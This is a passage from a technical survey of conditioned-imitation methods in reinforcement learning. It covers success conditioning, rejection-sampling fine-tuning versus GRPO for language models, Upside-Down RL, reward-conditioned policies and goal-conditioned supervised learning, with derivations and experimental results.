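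### The optimisation problem it solves

Success conditioning doesn't look like optimisation, since it computes no values and no policy gradients. Russo showed that it nevertheless solves a trust-region problem exactly. A trust-region method maximises an estimate of the improvement while limiting how far the policy may move. The usual estimate is

$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$$

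where $d(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$ under the old policy and $A = Q - V$ is the advantage. It ignores the fact that a new policy will visit different states, which is why the policy has to stay close. The success-conditioned policy maximises $L(\pi)$ subject to

$$\sum_s d^+(s)\,\chi^2\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s)\big) \;\le\; \sum_s d^+(s)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{V(s)^2}$$

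where $d^+(s)$ counts visits during successful attempts only.

The proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In each state, the estimated improvement is proportional to the inner product of the relative change in the policy, $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}} - 1$, and the relative advantage, $A/V$. The constraint limits the first vector to at most the length of the second, so the inner product is largest when the two are equal. Setting $\pi/\pi_{\text{old}} - 1 = A/V$ recovers $\pi = \pi_{\text{old}}\,Q/V$.

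The theorem defines the permitted distance as exactly the distance that the update travels, so its constraint is to some extent fitted to the update, and a trainer can't choose a larger limit. The type of distance is more informative. Chi-squared distance heavily penalises raising the probability of actions that the old policy rarely took, but tolerates dropping common ones. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a standard policy-gradient method, uses a distance with the opposite bias. The KL penalty in advantage-weighted regression also discourages raising the probability of rare actions, but less severely. For a fixed limit, an action of probability $\delta$ can rise to a probability of order $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under KL, but only $\sqrt{\delta}$ under chi-squared. If $\delta$ is one in a million, these are about 0.07 and 0.001, ignoring constants.

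### When "success" stands in for something else

Tasks with graded returns have no natural definition of success, so trainers often count an attempt as successful if its return passes a threshold. Russo argues that the known failures of return conditioning come from this substitution. If $\tilde Q$ and $\tilde V$ are the probabilities of passing the threshold, then in each state

$$\frac{\text{gain from conditioning on the stand-in}}{\text{gain from conditioning on the true objective}} = \sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\tilde Q)/\tilde V^2}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)/V^2}} \;\times\; \operatorname{Corr}(Q, \tilde Q)$$

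Here "gain" means the one-step gain in the true return. The square root is large if the threshold separates the actions more sharply than the average return does, and the correlation indicates whether the threshold puts them in the right order.

In the ten-episode log, imitating only the successes can raise or lower the mean return, depending on the threshold for success. Return weighting raises the mean return by 0.05. If success means a return of at least 1, the safe action always succeeds and the gamble succeeds one time in five. The square root is then 2.67 and the correlation is 1, so the mean return rises by 0.05 × 2.67 × 1 = 0.13, from 0.8 to 0.93. If success means a return of at least 3, only the gamble can succeed. The square root rises to 4 but the correlation is $-1$, so the mean return falls by 0.2, to 0.6.

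Russo found the same pattern in a simulated choice among 100 actions. Ninety-nine of them had a mean reward of 0.5 but very spread-out outcomes, and one reliably returned about 0.9. Moderately high thresholds did much better than faithful conditioning because the reliable action nearly always passed them. Above a certain threshold, only the volatile actions could pass, and the policy got worse.

The formula accounts for failures caused by chance, and it implies that a faithful criterion fails only by changing the policy too little. But the formula describes exact conditioning, and return conditioning can also fail because the dataset is small or the network fits it poorly. No choice of success criterion removes those problems.

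### Repeating the fit

Russo worried that repeated rounds could stall, because nothing in the method forces the agent to explore. The convergence theorem of Brun and Sun, described in the section on RWR, settles this for exact updates. Unlike the theorem of Štrupl and colleagues, it covers pass/fail tasks, which give a reward of zero at every step before the last. It requires Bellman's equation to have a single finite solution for every policy, which holds if every episode is certain to end. If the first policy never succeeds from some state, the analysis has to treat that state as a dead end, even if a better policy could succeed there.

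In the two-action example, each round multiplies the odds of the better action by the ratio of the success rates. With success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, its probability reaches 90% after two rounds. With 0.62 and 0.58, this takes 33 rounds. For one-step problems, Brun and Sun also prove a bound that doesn't depend on how close the second-best action is. If $D$ is the first policy's probability of choosing a best action, $\log(1/D)/\varepsilon$ rounds bring the success rate within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Even if $D$ is one in a thousand, 139 rounds guarantee a gap of at most 0.05.

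Problems with many steps are less well understood. The explicit rate requires discounting, so for an undiscounted pass/fail task, the theory guarantees convergence but doesn't bound the number of rounds. Even with discounting, the bound is too loose to predict that number. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a best first action worth at least 0.5 in every state, the bound's exponent $p$ is about 98.

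### Training language models on their own correct answers

People now use this loop mainly to train language models. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the environment just appends the token. A checker scores the finished answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running a program against tests.

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) traces several versions of this method. STaR (2022) repeatedly fine-tunes a model on its own reasoning attempts that reached the correct answer. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT, 2023) adds correct solutions collected from models to the training data. ReST (2023) and ReST-EM (2024) alternate between sampling from the latest model and training on the better samples. Researchers often call the repeated form expert iteration. Russo notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning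 model, used the same method to stabilise their reinforcement learning.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that "rejection sampling" refers to two procedures. Many papers use the name for best-of-$n$ selection, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. True rejection sampling accepts or rejects each answer separately so that the accepted ones follow a chosen target distribution. With pass/fail scores the difference is small, because best-of-$n$ picks a correct answer whenever it draws one. But if all $n$ answers fail, it still returns a wrong one.

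In theory, one round should be enough with a deterministic checker, because a model that imitates the correct answers perfectly never writes a wrong one. Sarangi and Sinha (2026) point out in *Learning from Failures* that exact success conditioning then already has a success rate of 1 wherever the old model sometimes succeeds. The identity above gives the same result. If a whole answer counts as one action, $Q$ is either 0 or 1, so its variance is $V(1-V)$ and the relative gain is $(1-V)/V$, which raises the success rate from $V$ to 1.

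Real models fall short of this for three reasons. First, the fit is imperfect. Russo shows that in a deterministic environment, a model whose log loss per answer is $\Delta$ above the ideal has a success rate within $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$ of the ideal one, so an excess of 0.02 could lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points. Second, the bound applies only to the prompts that the loss covers, so new prompts are a further source of error. Third, if the model never solves a prompt, there is nothing to imitate. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, stress that this last limit applies to every policy-gradient method when all the rewards are zero.

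Davis and Recht also worked out what each method maximises. Let $p$ be the model's probability of answering a prompt correctly. REINFORCE climbs $p$, averaged over prompts. Rejection sampling, if the trainer averages over the correct answers to each prompt, climbs approximately $\log p$, because

$$\nabla \log p = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log \pi(y) \mid y \text{ is correct}\big]$$

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) is the policy-gradient method that DeepSeek-R1 made popular. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Its objective is close to $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

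All three objectives increase with $p$, so they have the same optimum if the model can reach $p = 1$ on every prompt. They differ in how they weight prompts during training. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of $p$ by 1, rejection sampling by $1/p$ and GRPO by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Rejection sampling therefore gives a prompt with $p = 0.1$ nine times the weight of a prompt with $p = 0.9$. GRPO gives both a weight of about 3.3, compared with 2 for a prompt with $p = 0.5$.

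This emphasis on hard prompts disappears if the trainer pools all the correct answers into one dataset. Each prompt then contributes examples in proportion to $p$, so easy prompts dominate the data. This weighting cancels the factor $1/p$, and the first gradient step is the same as REINFORCE's.

### A controlled comparison with policy gradients

Chaudhry compared pooled rejection sampling (RFT) with GRPO on the same prompts, with the same checker. Each prompt asked the model to filter and transform a range of integers and report a single number, such as the count or the median. Both methods trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of added weights, on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model. RFT sampled 192 answers per prompt once, before any training on the task, and trained on all the correct ones. GRPO took 300 steps, each with fresh answers from the current model. On the sets of 100 prompts,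 each method sampled 19,200 answers in total. To give RFT a fair chance, Chaudhry tried 27 settings for it but took GRPO's settings unchanged from earlier work.

The table shows the percentage of 300 new problems that each model solved, averaged over three training runs. The "curated" prompts are those the untrained model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The untrained model scored 67.3%.

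| Training prompts | RFT, one round | RFT, three rounds | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9 | – | 74.3 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6 | – | 78.8 |
| 73 curated | 66.9 | 70.1 | 77.8 |

One round of RFT hardly changed the score, while GRPO raised it by 7 to 11.5 points. Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems, which accounted for 85% of it with mixed prompts, 76% with curated prompts and 56% with easy prompts. On the 100 hardest problems, the untrained model scored 29%, the RFT models 23–30% and the GRPO model trained on mixed prompts 58%. The pooling effect is visible in RFT's training data, where the 34 hard prompts among the 100 mixed prompts supplied only 595 of the 7,961 examples. Chaudhry suggests that capping the number of answers per prompt might narrow the gap.

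GRPO made the model solve the same problems much more reliably, but did not teach it to solve new kinds of problem. Given 64 attempts, the untrained model already solved 98 of the first 100 test problems at least once, and the GRPO models did no better.

Sampling again from the improved model helped a little, with three rounds of RFT recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points between RFT and GRPO on curated prompts. That gain is uncertain because running the same model on a different machine changed scores by up to 2.3 points. The other 7.7 points could come from several differences that the experiment didn't separate. GRPO used failed answers, refreshed its data 300 times, had a higher learning rate, and sampled more answers on the curated prompts.

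The gap was smaller in an earlier comparison. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that RAFT, which trains only on correct samples, was competitive with GRPO. It attributed GRPO's main advantage to dropping prompts whose answers were all wrong, rather than to normalising rewards. Chaudhry points to two differences in the setup. RAFT sampled from the current model at every iteration, and its prompts came from a pool of about 860,000 problems. In theory, the first difference should matter more, because filtering fresh data before each gradient step is REINFORCE, up to the step size. A frequently refreshed version of success conditioning should therefore behave like a policy-gradient method. The evidence against RFT applies mainly to training for a long time on one batch from an old model.

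### Using the failures as well

If a model succeeds one time in ten, success conditioning throws away 90% of what it writes. The discarded answers contain usable information because the old policy is a mixture of the two conditioned policies:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = V\,\pi_{\text{success}} + (1-V)\,\pi_{\text{failure}}$$

In the example with success rates of 0.9 and 0.3, successful attempts choose the better action 75% of the time and failed ones 12.5% of the time. Weighting these by the shares of attempts that succeed and fail gives the original policy's probability of choosing the better action, $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.125 = 0.5$. *NFT* (2025) rearranges this equation to write the failure policy in terms of the success policy, so fitting the failure policy to wrong answers by maximum likelihood also trains the success policy. With unlimited data the target is the same as before, so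 any benefit comes from using more of a limited sample.

Failures are also useful because a solution can reach the correct answer through bad reasoning. The checker tests only the final answer, but the model is trained to imitate every step. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) found that training on correct solutions alone could strengthen spurious correlations so much that more data didn't help or made the model worse. Adding examples of steps that led to wrong answers helped the model unlearn these correlations, and the combined training is equivalent to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning.

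Sarangi and Sinha asked when failures can improve on success conditioning even with a perfect fit. With a deterministic checker they can't, because the success rate is already 1. Any gain in mathematics must therefore come from imperfect fitting or limited data. The answer changes when outcomes are noisy, as with human ratings. Sarangi and Sinha studied a loss that adds a comparison between a successful action $a_+$ and a failed action $a_-$ in the same state:

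$$\max\!\left(0,\; \delta - \log\frac{\pi(a_+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_+ \mid s)} + \log\frac{\pi(a_- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_- \mid s)}\right)$$

The margin $\delta$ in the comparison sets the target separation between the two actions, relative to the old policy. The success-only log loss remains, with weight $\lambda$.

With two actions, success conditioning shifts the log-odds of the better action by the logarithm of the ratio of success rates, which is only 0.067 for rates of 0.62 and 0.58. The comparison alone shifts them by $\delta$, and the combined loss gives a shift between the two. If $\delta$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is small, the better action's probability rises to 73%, and the success rate rises to 0.609, compared with 0.6007 under success conditioning alone. If $\delta$ is below 0.067, the comparison makes the shift smaller, and the result is worse than success conditioning.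 For one-step problems with any number of actions, Sarangi and Sinha proved that the combined loss does at least as well as success conditioning once $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are both large enough. It does strictly better if the actions that can succeed have different success rates.

The theorem assumes exact success rates. With few samples, an action can look better by chance, and a large margin then pushes the policy towards it just as strongly as towards an action that is better. The guarantee also fails for tasks with several steps, because an action's success rate then depends on what the policy does later. Sarangi and Sinha constructed such a task in which the combined loss does worse than success conditioning for every choice of $\delta$ and $\lambda$.

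They tested the idea on document retrieval, training a model to generate short identifiers for 8.84 million web passages while a second model scored their relevance. From an early checkpoint, the average score was 0.530 before fine-tuning, 0.647 with success conditioning and 0.684 with the combined loss. From the final checkpoint, the scores were 0.631, 0.695 and 0.723. Part of the combined loss's lead over success conditioning may reflect tuning, since its setting was the best of 45 on validation data and success conditioning had only one setting. DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, scored 0.490 and 0.651, below success conditioning both times.

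## Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning

Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning (UDRL) is a form of conditioned imitation, so it can learn from weaker attempts too, whereas success conditioning discards every attempt that missed its one outcome.

### Returns as inputs

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, Schmidhuber (2019) proposed swapping the inputs and outputs of an action-value function. UDRL's network takes a state, a desired return and a horizon, and outputs a probability for each action. The horizon is the number of steps allowed for earning the return. The desired return and horizon together form the command.

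The horizon matters because the right action for a given return can depend on how many steps the agent should take to reach it. *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two actions in the starting state. The first earns a reward of 2 and leads to a state where the only action earns −1. The second earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent should therefore take the second action to get a return of 1 in one step, and the first to get it in two.

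The training examples come from hindsight relabelling. For any two time steps in the agent's history, the command is the reward collected between them and the number of steps, and the target is the action at the earlier step. A trial of 1,000 steps contains about half a million such pairs. Because the command includes the horizon, the method needs no discount factor. While the network trains, a copy of it acts in the environment under commands that can specify a return up to twice the highest so far.

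Schmidhuber also described "more than" commands. The learner sets the commanded return to half or three quarters of what a segment earned and adds an input of 1, which means "at least this much". Many more trajectories satisfy such a command than satisfy a command for an exact return.

This relabelling scheme was for deterministic environments. If rewards are random, Schmidhuber suggested estimating the average reward of each action in each state and building the commands from those averages. In the ten-episode log, every gamble would then be labelled 0.6, including the lucky one, and every safe episode 1. The highest return to request would be 1, and requesting it gives the safe action. If the next state is random too, averaging immediate rewards isn't enough. The learner has to compute expected returns by dynamic programming, applying Bellman's equation from state to state, so it needs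 the value estimates that the simple version avoids. Schmidhuber acknowledged that this borrows central parts of traditional RL.

### The algorithm step by step

Srivastava and colleagues turned the deterministic scheme into a working algorithm and applied it to mildly random tasks as well. With a small number of states, the ideal policy is a ratio of counts:

$$B(a \mid s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

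Here $d^r$ is the desired return and $d^h$ the horizon. $N$ is the number of recorded segments that start in state $s$, last $d^h$ steps and earn exactly $d^r$, and $N^a$ is the number of those that begin with action $a$. The ratio $N^a/N$ is the conditioned fit from the background section, with the return over the next $d^h$ steps as the outcome. In larger problems most of the counts are zero, so a neural network, called the behaviour function, learns to approximate the ratio.

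The training loop has six steps. The numbers are the settings that a search found best for the different tasks.

1. The agent plays 30 to 50 warm-up episodes with random actions and stores them in a replay buffer.
2. The buffer keeps only the episodes with the highest returns so far, between 50 and 600 of them.
3. The learner draws a random episode and a random step in it. The inputs are the state at that step, the return from there to the end and the number of steps left, and the target is the recorded action. The network minimises the log loss over 150 to 750 batches of such examples.
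4. The learner picks the best few episodes in the buffer and computes the mean $M$ and standard deviation $S$ of their returns. The next commands request a return drawn uniformly from $M$ to $M+S$, with the episodes' mean length as the horizon.
5. The agent plays 20 episodes under these commands. After each step it subtracts the reward received from the desired return, and 1 from the horizon.
6. The new episodes go into the buffer, and the loop returns to step 2.

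Step 3 uses only trailing segments, which run to the end of the episode. This discards most of the half-million pairs, but the aim in these tasks is to maximize the total return by the end of the episode, so the network needs to handle only commands whose horizon extends to that point.

The loss does not favour high returns. The policy improves because the buffer drops weaker episodes and because the commands specify higher returns, though these commands work only if the network extrapolates sensibly or a randomly sampled action turns out well. Theorists usually study an idealised loop, episodic UDRL (eUDRL), that does not sort episodes by return.

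The choice of commands assumes that the agent can repeat a high return. In the ten-episode log, if step 4 uses only the best episode, the command is a return of 3 and the agent gambles. Srivastava and colleagues state this assumption and say that very random environments would need an explicit model of which commands are feasible.

The network's design turned out to be important. When they simply appended the command to the state, results varied so much between runs that good settings were hard to find. Early in training, a network can reduce its loss while almost ignoring the command, because the data contain little variety. Their remedy was to multiply the two inputs together. In the "gated" version, with state $o$ and command $c$, the first layer computes

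$$y = f(Vo + q)\cdot\sigma(Uc + p)$$

where $U$, $V$, $p$ and $q$ are learned, $f$ is the usual nonlinearity and $\sigma$ squashes its input to between 0 and 1. The command therefore scales every feature of the state.

### Experiments on four tasks

The experiments used two tasks with discrete actions and two with continuous actions. In Lunar Lander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft. In TakeCover, which is built on the game Doom, it sees the screen and dodges fireballs. In the continuous tasks, it controls a three-link robot in a viscous fluid (Swimmer) and balances a two-link pendulum on a cart.

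Srivastava and colleagues tuned every algorithm by random search, with 72 to 256 configurations per task, and then ran the best one 20 times with new random seeds. Training lasted 10 million steps on tasks with discrete actions and 5 million on tasks with continuous actions. The baselines were DQN and A2C for discrete actions, and TRPO, PPO and DDPG for continuous actions. A2C and DDPG are actor-critic methods, which combine a policy gradient with a learned value function. The baselines were established algorithms but not the strongest of the time, so beating them was only a moderate test.

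UDRL was also tested on versions of the tasks in which the agent received its whole reward at the last step. Such delays are hard for methods that pass value estimates back one step at a time. UDRL labels each action with the return from that step to the end of the episode, so it doesn't need to pass estimates back across the delay.

| Task | Ordinary rewards | All reward at the last step |
|---|---|---|
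| Lunar Lander | All methods solved it; UDRL was level with DQN and behind A2C | UDRL kept much of its performance; A2C with 20-step returns was the only baseline to do well |
| TakeCover | UDRL comfortably beat DQN and A2C | Not reported |
| Swimmer | UDRL beat TRPO and PPO and was level with DDPG | UDRL kept much of its performance |
| Double pendulum | UDRL was much slower than the baselines, and some runs failed | UDRL improved, and came near PPO's result with ordinary rewards |

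On TakeCover, the baselines sometimes reached high scores and then collapsed at the next evaluation, which lowered their averages. In the delayed-reward tests, only Lunar Lander had a new hyperparameter search. On the other tasks, every algorithm kept its hyperparameters from the ordinary version, and the baselines might have done better with new tuning.

To find out whether the trained agents followed commands or had learned one good policy, Srivastava and colleagues requested a range of returns and averaged 100 episodes for each. For one Lunar Lander agent, the correlation between requested and achieved returns was about 0.98, even though the later stages of training used mostly high-return episodes. Two agents trained on the delayed version of Lunar Lander differed only in their random seed, but one tracked its commands closely while the other scored above 200 for almost any request. On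 TakeCover, where monsters appear at random, requesting higher returns increased the spread of the achieved returns rather than their mean.

### Reward-Conditioned Policies

In the same month, Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, published nearly the same idea, which they had reached from advantage-weighted regression (AWR). They started from a similar constrained problem: maximise the return while keeping the distribution of trajectories close to that of the data. If $\tau$ is a trajectory, $Z$ its return and $\mu$ the policy that collected the data, the solution is

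$$p^*(\tau, Z) \propto p_\mu(\tau, Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

AWR turns this kind of solution into weights on the regression. Kumar and colleagues instead split it into two parts:

$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_\mu(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_\mu(Z)\, e^{Z/\beta}$$

The left-hand part is an unweighted fit conditioned on the return. The exponential appears only on the right, in the choice of return to request. No example has a tiny weight, so the regression uses all of its data.

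In a one-step problem, the two routes give exactly the same behaviour. With $\beta = 1$, the ten-episode log leads to requesting a return of 3 with probability 53%, 1 with probability 36% and 0 with probability 11%. The conditioned policy gambles for 3 and for 0 and plays safe for 1, so overall it gambles 64% of the time. Exponentially weighted regression on the same log also gives 64%. Switching methods therefore doesn't remove the preference for risky actions. In longer random tasks the split isn't exact, because the derivation treats the environment's transitions as independent of the requested return, but lucky transitions are more common than usual among trajectories that earned a high return.

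The algorithm has two variants. RCP-R conditions on the return and RCP-A on the advantage, estimated as in AWR. Unlike UDRL, both keep the most recent 100,000 steps rather than the best episodes, use discounting and have no horizon input. They sample the requested value from a normal distribution whose mean and spread follow a soft maximum of the values in the buffer.

Srivastava and colleagues pointed out that RCP-R labels each training step with the return still to come, but keeps the requested return fixed for the whole episode when the agent acts. If every step earns a reward of 1, without discounting, a state about 10 steps from the end of a 100-step episode has a label of about 10 in training, but the policy is given 100 there when it acts. UDRL avoids this mismatch by subtracting each reward from the requested return.

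Conditioning on the advantage also largely avoids the problem, because a request for "much better than usual" makes sense in any state. On three continuous-control tasks and Lunar Lander, RCP-A beat TRPO and did as well as PPO or better, while RCP-R only matched plain RWR. On fixed datasets of a million steps from a half-trained policy, RCP-A improved on that policy, while RCP-R did about as well as behaviour cloning. But the better-performing RCP-A has to learn a value function, so it loses some of the method's simplicity.

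Adding exponential weights to the regression substantially improved both variants, though the derivation doesn't call for them. RCP-A then performed about as well as AWR, but Kumar and colleagues concluded that the best RL methods still did better. On Lunar Lander, they reported a score of 238 for RCP-A and quoted about 150 for the first version of UDRL. The revised UDRL paper reports averages above 200, and Srivastava and colleagues warn against comparing results from different code. Both groups found that networks do better when they multiply the command with the state than when they append it to the state.

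### How the early results have held up

Online UDRL works on small benchmarks, but it hasn't become a serious rival to standard RL. In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues, including Schmidhuber and Srivastava, wrote that command-conditioned methods had done very well offline but "still struggle to achieve competitive results" online. They suspected this was because the replay buffer fills with high returns as commands become more ambitious, and the network forgets how to produce lower ones.

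The experiments tested commands for "more than", "less than" or "exactly" a given return. In a game with six levers, where lever $i$ always gives a reward of $i$, the agents learned all three meanings. On CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, "exactly" commands produced roughly the requested return, "more than" commands produced slightly more, and "less than" commands produced far less than the limit.

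An independent reimplementation had mixed results. Cardenas-Cartagena, Falzari and colleagues (2024), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning for More Interpretable Optimal Control*, trained agents for 500 episodes on three tasks and compared a neural network with decision-tree ensembles, whose choices are easier to inspect. On CartPole, the network scored 199.9 when the requested score was 200, the maximum. On Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, it scored $-75$ for a request of $-63$. On Lunar Lander, it scored $-157$ for a request of 49. A random forest did best there with $-55$, far below the 200 that counts as solved. These results don't contradict the original one, because the network was plain and 500 episodes are a small fraction of the original 10 million steps. But they suggest that UDRL's success on Lunar Lander depended on a lot of data and careful design.

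*Upside Down Reinforcement Learning with Policy Generators* (Di Ventura, Ashley and colleagues, 2025) trains a network that takes a desired return as its command and outputs all the weights of a separate policy network, rather than an action. The agent runs that policy, records its return, and trains the generator to output the same weights when given that return. To stop common returns from dominating, the buffer groups policies by return and samples each group at a chosen rate. Over 20 runs, the method matched GoGePo, a similar generator that also needs a learned evaluator, on Hopper (a one-legged robot), with a mean return of 2,070. On Swimmer it scored 300 to GoGePo's 320. Its final results varied more between runs than GoGePo's. AWR had already scored higher on an older version of Hopper, so the results are competitive only among a narrow set of methods.

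According to *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the approach has had its greatest success when combined with transformers on fixed datasets, as in Decision Transformer. *All You Need Is Supervised Learning* (Arulkumaran, Ashley and colleagues, 2022) showed that one UDRL agent could also handle imitation, goal-reaching and meta-RL, in which an agent learns to adapt to new tasks. In *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022), the command is a list of returns, one for each of several competing objectives.

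Getting a policy to follow commands closely has proved harder than the early Lunar Lander plot suggested. Yang and Zhang (2026) argue in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* that existing models often treat the requested return as just another numerical input, so a higher request doesn't reliably produce a better policy. They train an action-value function alongside the policy and use it to make the policy's expected return agree with the request. This improved both control and performance on D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Like RCP-A and Schmidhuber's own proposal for random environments, their method brings back value estimates.

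Theoretical work has also confirmed Schmidhuber's caution about randomness. A 2022 paper showed that the idealised loop can diverge in stochastic environments, although Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, it stays near-optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic.

Relabelling is most reliable when the outcome depends only on the agent's own output. Lin, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multitask Learning in Small Language Models Through Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model with 104 million parameters to write prompts for image generators. They labelled each of 52 million synthetic examples with its word count, placed at the front as a command. For requested lengths from 10 to 35 words, 93–98% of the model's prompts were within two words of the target. Word count is a fixed property of the text, so luck doesn't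 affect the labels. Training was a single supervised fit, without reward maximisation or new data from the model itself.

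## Goal-conditioned supervised learning

Upside-Down RL was designed mainly for commands that specify a return. A command can also specify a state to reach, such as a position for a robot's hand, in which case the designer doesn't need a reward function. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL) on this idea in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. GCSL runs conditioned imitation online and uses hindsight relabelling to supply the goals.

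### The training loop

GCSL aims to maximise the goal-reaching objective, which is the average probability that the agent is at the commanded goal when the episode ends:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\big[P(s_T = g \mid \pi, g)\big]$$

Here $p(g)$ is the distribution of goals that the user wants the agent to reach and $T$ is the length of the episode. The agent gets no credit for arriving early or for passing through the goal. Ghosh and colleagues chose this objective because it works well with relabelling. A trajectory that ends in some state always shows one way to be in that state at step $T$, but it may be a poor example of how to get there quickly.

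Each round has four steps:

1. Draw a goal from $p(g)$.
2. Run the current policy towards that goal for $T$ steps.
3. For every step $t$ and every later step $t+h$, store the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$, the goal $s_{t+h}$ and the horizon $h$.
4. Fit the policy by maximum likelihood to all the examples stored so far, including those from earlier rounds.

Every later state therefore serves as a label, so a 50-step trajectory yields 1,225 examples. The Upside-Down RL algorithm of Srivastava and colleagues used only segments that run to the end of the episode.

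The paper is inconsistent about whether the policy takes the remaining horizon as an input. The formal algorithm and the main text include it, but the appendix describes a network that takes only the state and the goal. The ablations also list the horizon input as a variant, so the main results almost certainly come from a policy without it. Adding the horizon sped up learning on Lunar Lander but hurt performance on a robotic pushing task, which Ghosh and colleagues attribute to poorer exploration.

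### The original experiments

Ghosh and colleagues tested GCSL on five simulated tasks: moving between four rooms, pushing a block with a robot arm, landing a spacecraft, opening a cabinet door, and turning a valve with a nine-joint claw. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and the score was the final distance from the goal, over five random seeds. The agent acted at random for the first 10,000 steps and then took its policy's most probable action. The baselines were PPO and TD3-HER, which learns action values from relabelled data.

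GCSL finished far closer to the goal than both baselines, PPO and TD3-HER, on pushing and claw manipulation, and slightly closer on Lunar Lander. It matched or beat them on the four-rooms task and did slightly worse than PPO on the door task. Across nine combinations of network size and update frequency, its results varied less than TD3-HER's. Starting from 200 expert demonstrations of pushing, GCSL kept improving, whereas TD3-HER barely improved on the policy it had cloned from them.

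In ablations, learning was much slower when a random policy collected all the data and somewhat slower when training used only the latest 10,000 steps. Performance also fell when the labels were limited to states at most three steps ahead.

### A lower bound on goal-reaching

Ghosh and colleagues proved a guarantee for a simplified version, in which one policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ collects all the data and only the final state serves as a label. The fit then maximises

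$$J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\, s_T,\, T-t)\Big]$$

and the theorem states that

$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\,\alpha^2 + C$$

The constant $C$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ over all states, goals and horizons. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in the action probabilities, so it lies between 0 and 1.

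The proof has two steps. The first considers only the trajectories that reached their commanded goal:

$$J_{\text{surr}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{g,\;\tau \sim \pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid g)}\Big[\mathbf{1}[s_T = g]\,\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, g, T-t)\Big]$$

A result from trust-region theory bounds the error from evaluating a new policy on the old policy's trajectories: $J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{surr}}(\pi) - 4T(T-1)\alpha^2 + C$. The second step adds the failed trajectories, relabelled with the states they reached. Log probabilities are never positive, so the extra terms can only lower the total, which gives $J_{\text{surr}}(\pi) \ge J_{\text{GCSL}}(\pi)$.

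The penalty makes the bound almost uninformative unless the policy hardly changes. With $T = 50$, the penalty $4T(T-1)\alpha^2$ is $9{,}800\alpha^2$, which exceeds 1 once $\alpha$ passes 0.0101. $J$ is a probability, so it can't be larger than 1. A shift of about one percentage point in the action probabilities of a single state is enough to reach that threshold, and refitting a network usually changes them by much more.

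Applying Dayan and Hinton's argument for reward-weighted regression (RWR) to whole trajectories avoids the penalty. Because $x \ge 1 + \log x$ for any positive $x$, reweighting the old policy's successes by $x = \pi(\tau \mid g)/\pi_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid g)$ gives $J(\pi) \ge J_{\text{surr}}(\pi) + C$, however much the policy changes.

The second step causes a more serious problem. Raising a lower bound is certain to raise the objective only if the two are equal at the current policy. They are equal for the version with $J_{\text{surr}}$ and no penalty, but adding the relabelled failures creates a gap. A new policy can then raise $J_{\text{GCSL}}$ by fitting the failures better and the successes worse, and its probability of reaching the commanded goal may fall. Ghosh and colleagues showed that the gap from relabelling disappears if the old policy never fails, or if its failed trajectories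 have the same distribution as its successful ones.

Their second theorem is more useful, but it covers only deterministic environments. Suppose the data-collecting policy tries every action, and the learned policy is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the exact fit for every state, goal and horizon. The learned policy's probability of reaching the goal is then within $\varepsilon T$ of the best possible. For $T = 50$ steps and $\varepsilon = 0.002$, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. The exact fit chooses only actions that led to the goal in the data, and because the environment is deterministic, it can always reach the goal again. One round of fitting is therefore enough. Both theorems assume that the policy takes the horizon as an input, so neither covers the version that Ghosh and colleagues mainly tested.

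### Averaging across goals

In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (2022), Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues showed how relabelling can make a policy worse. Their analysis splits each round into two steps. The agent acts towards many goals, but the relabelled data don't record which goal it was pursuing when it chose an action. The fit therefore starts from an average of the policies for the different goals:

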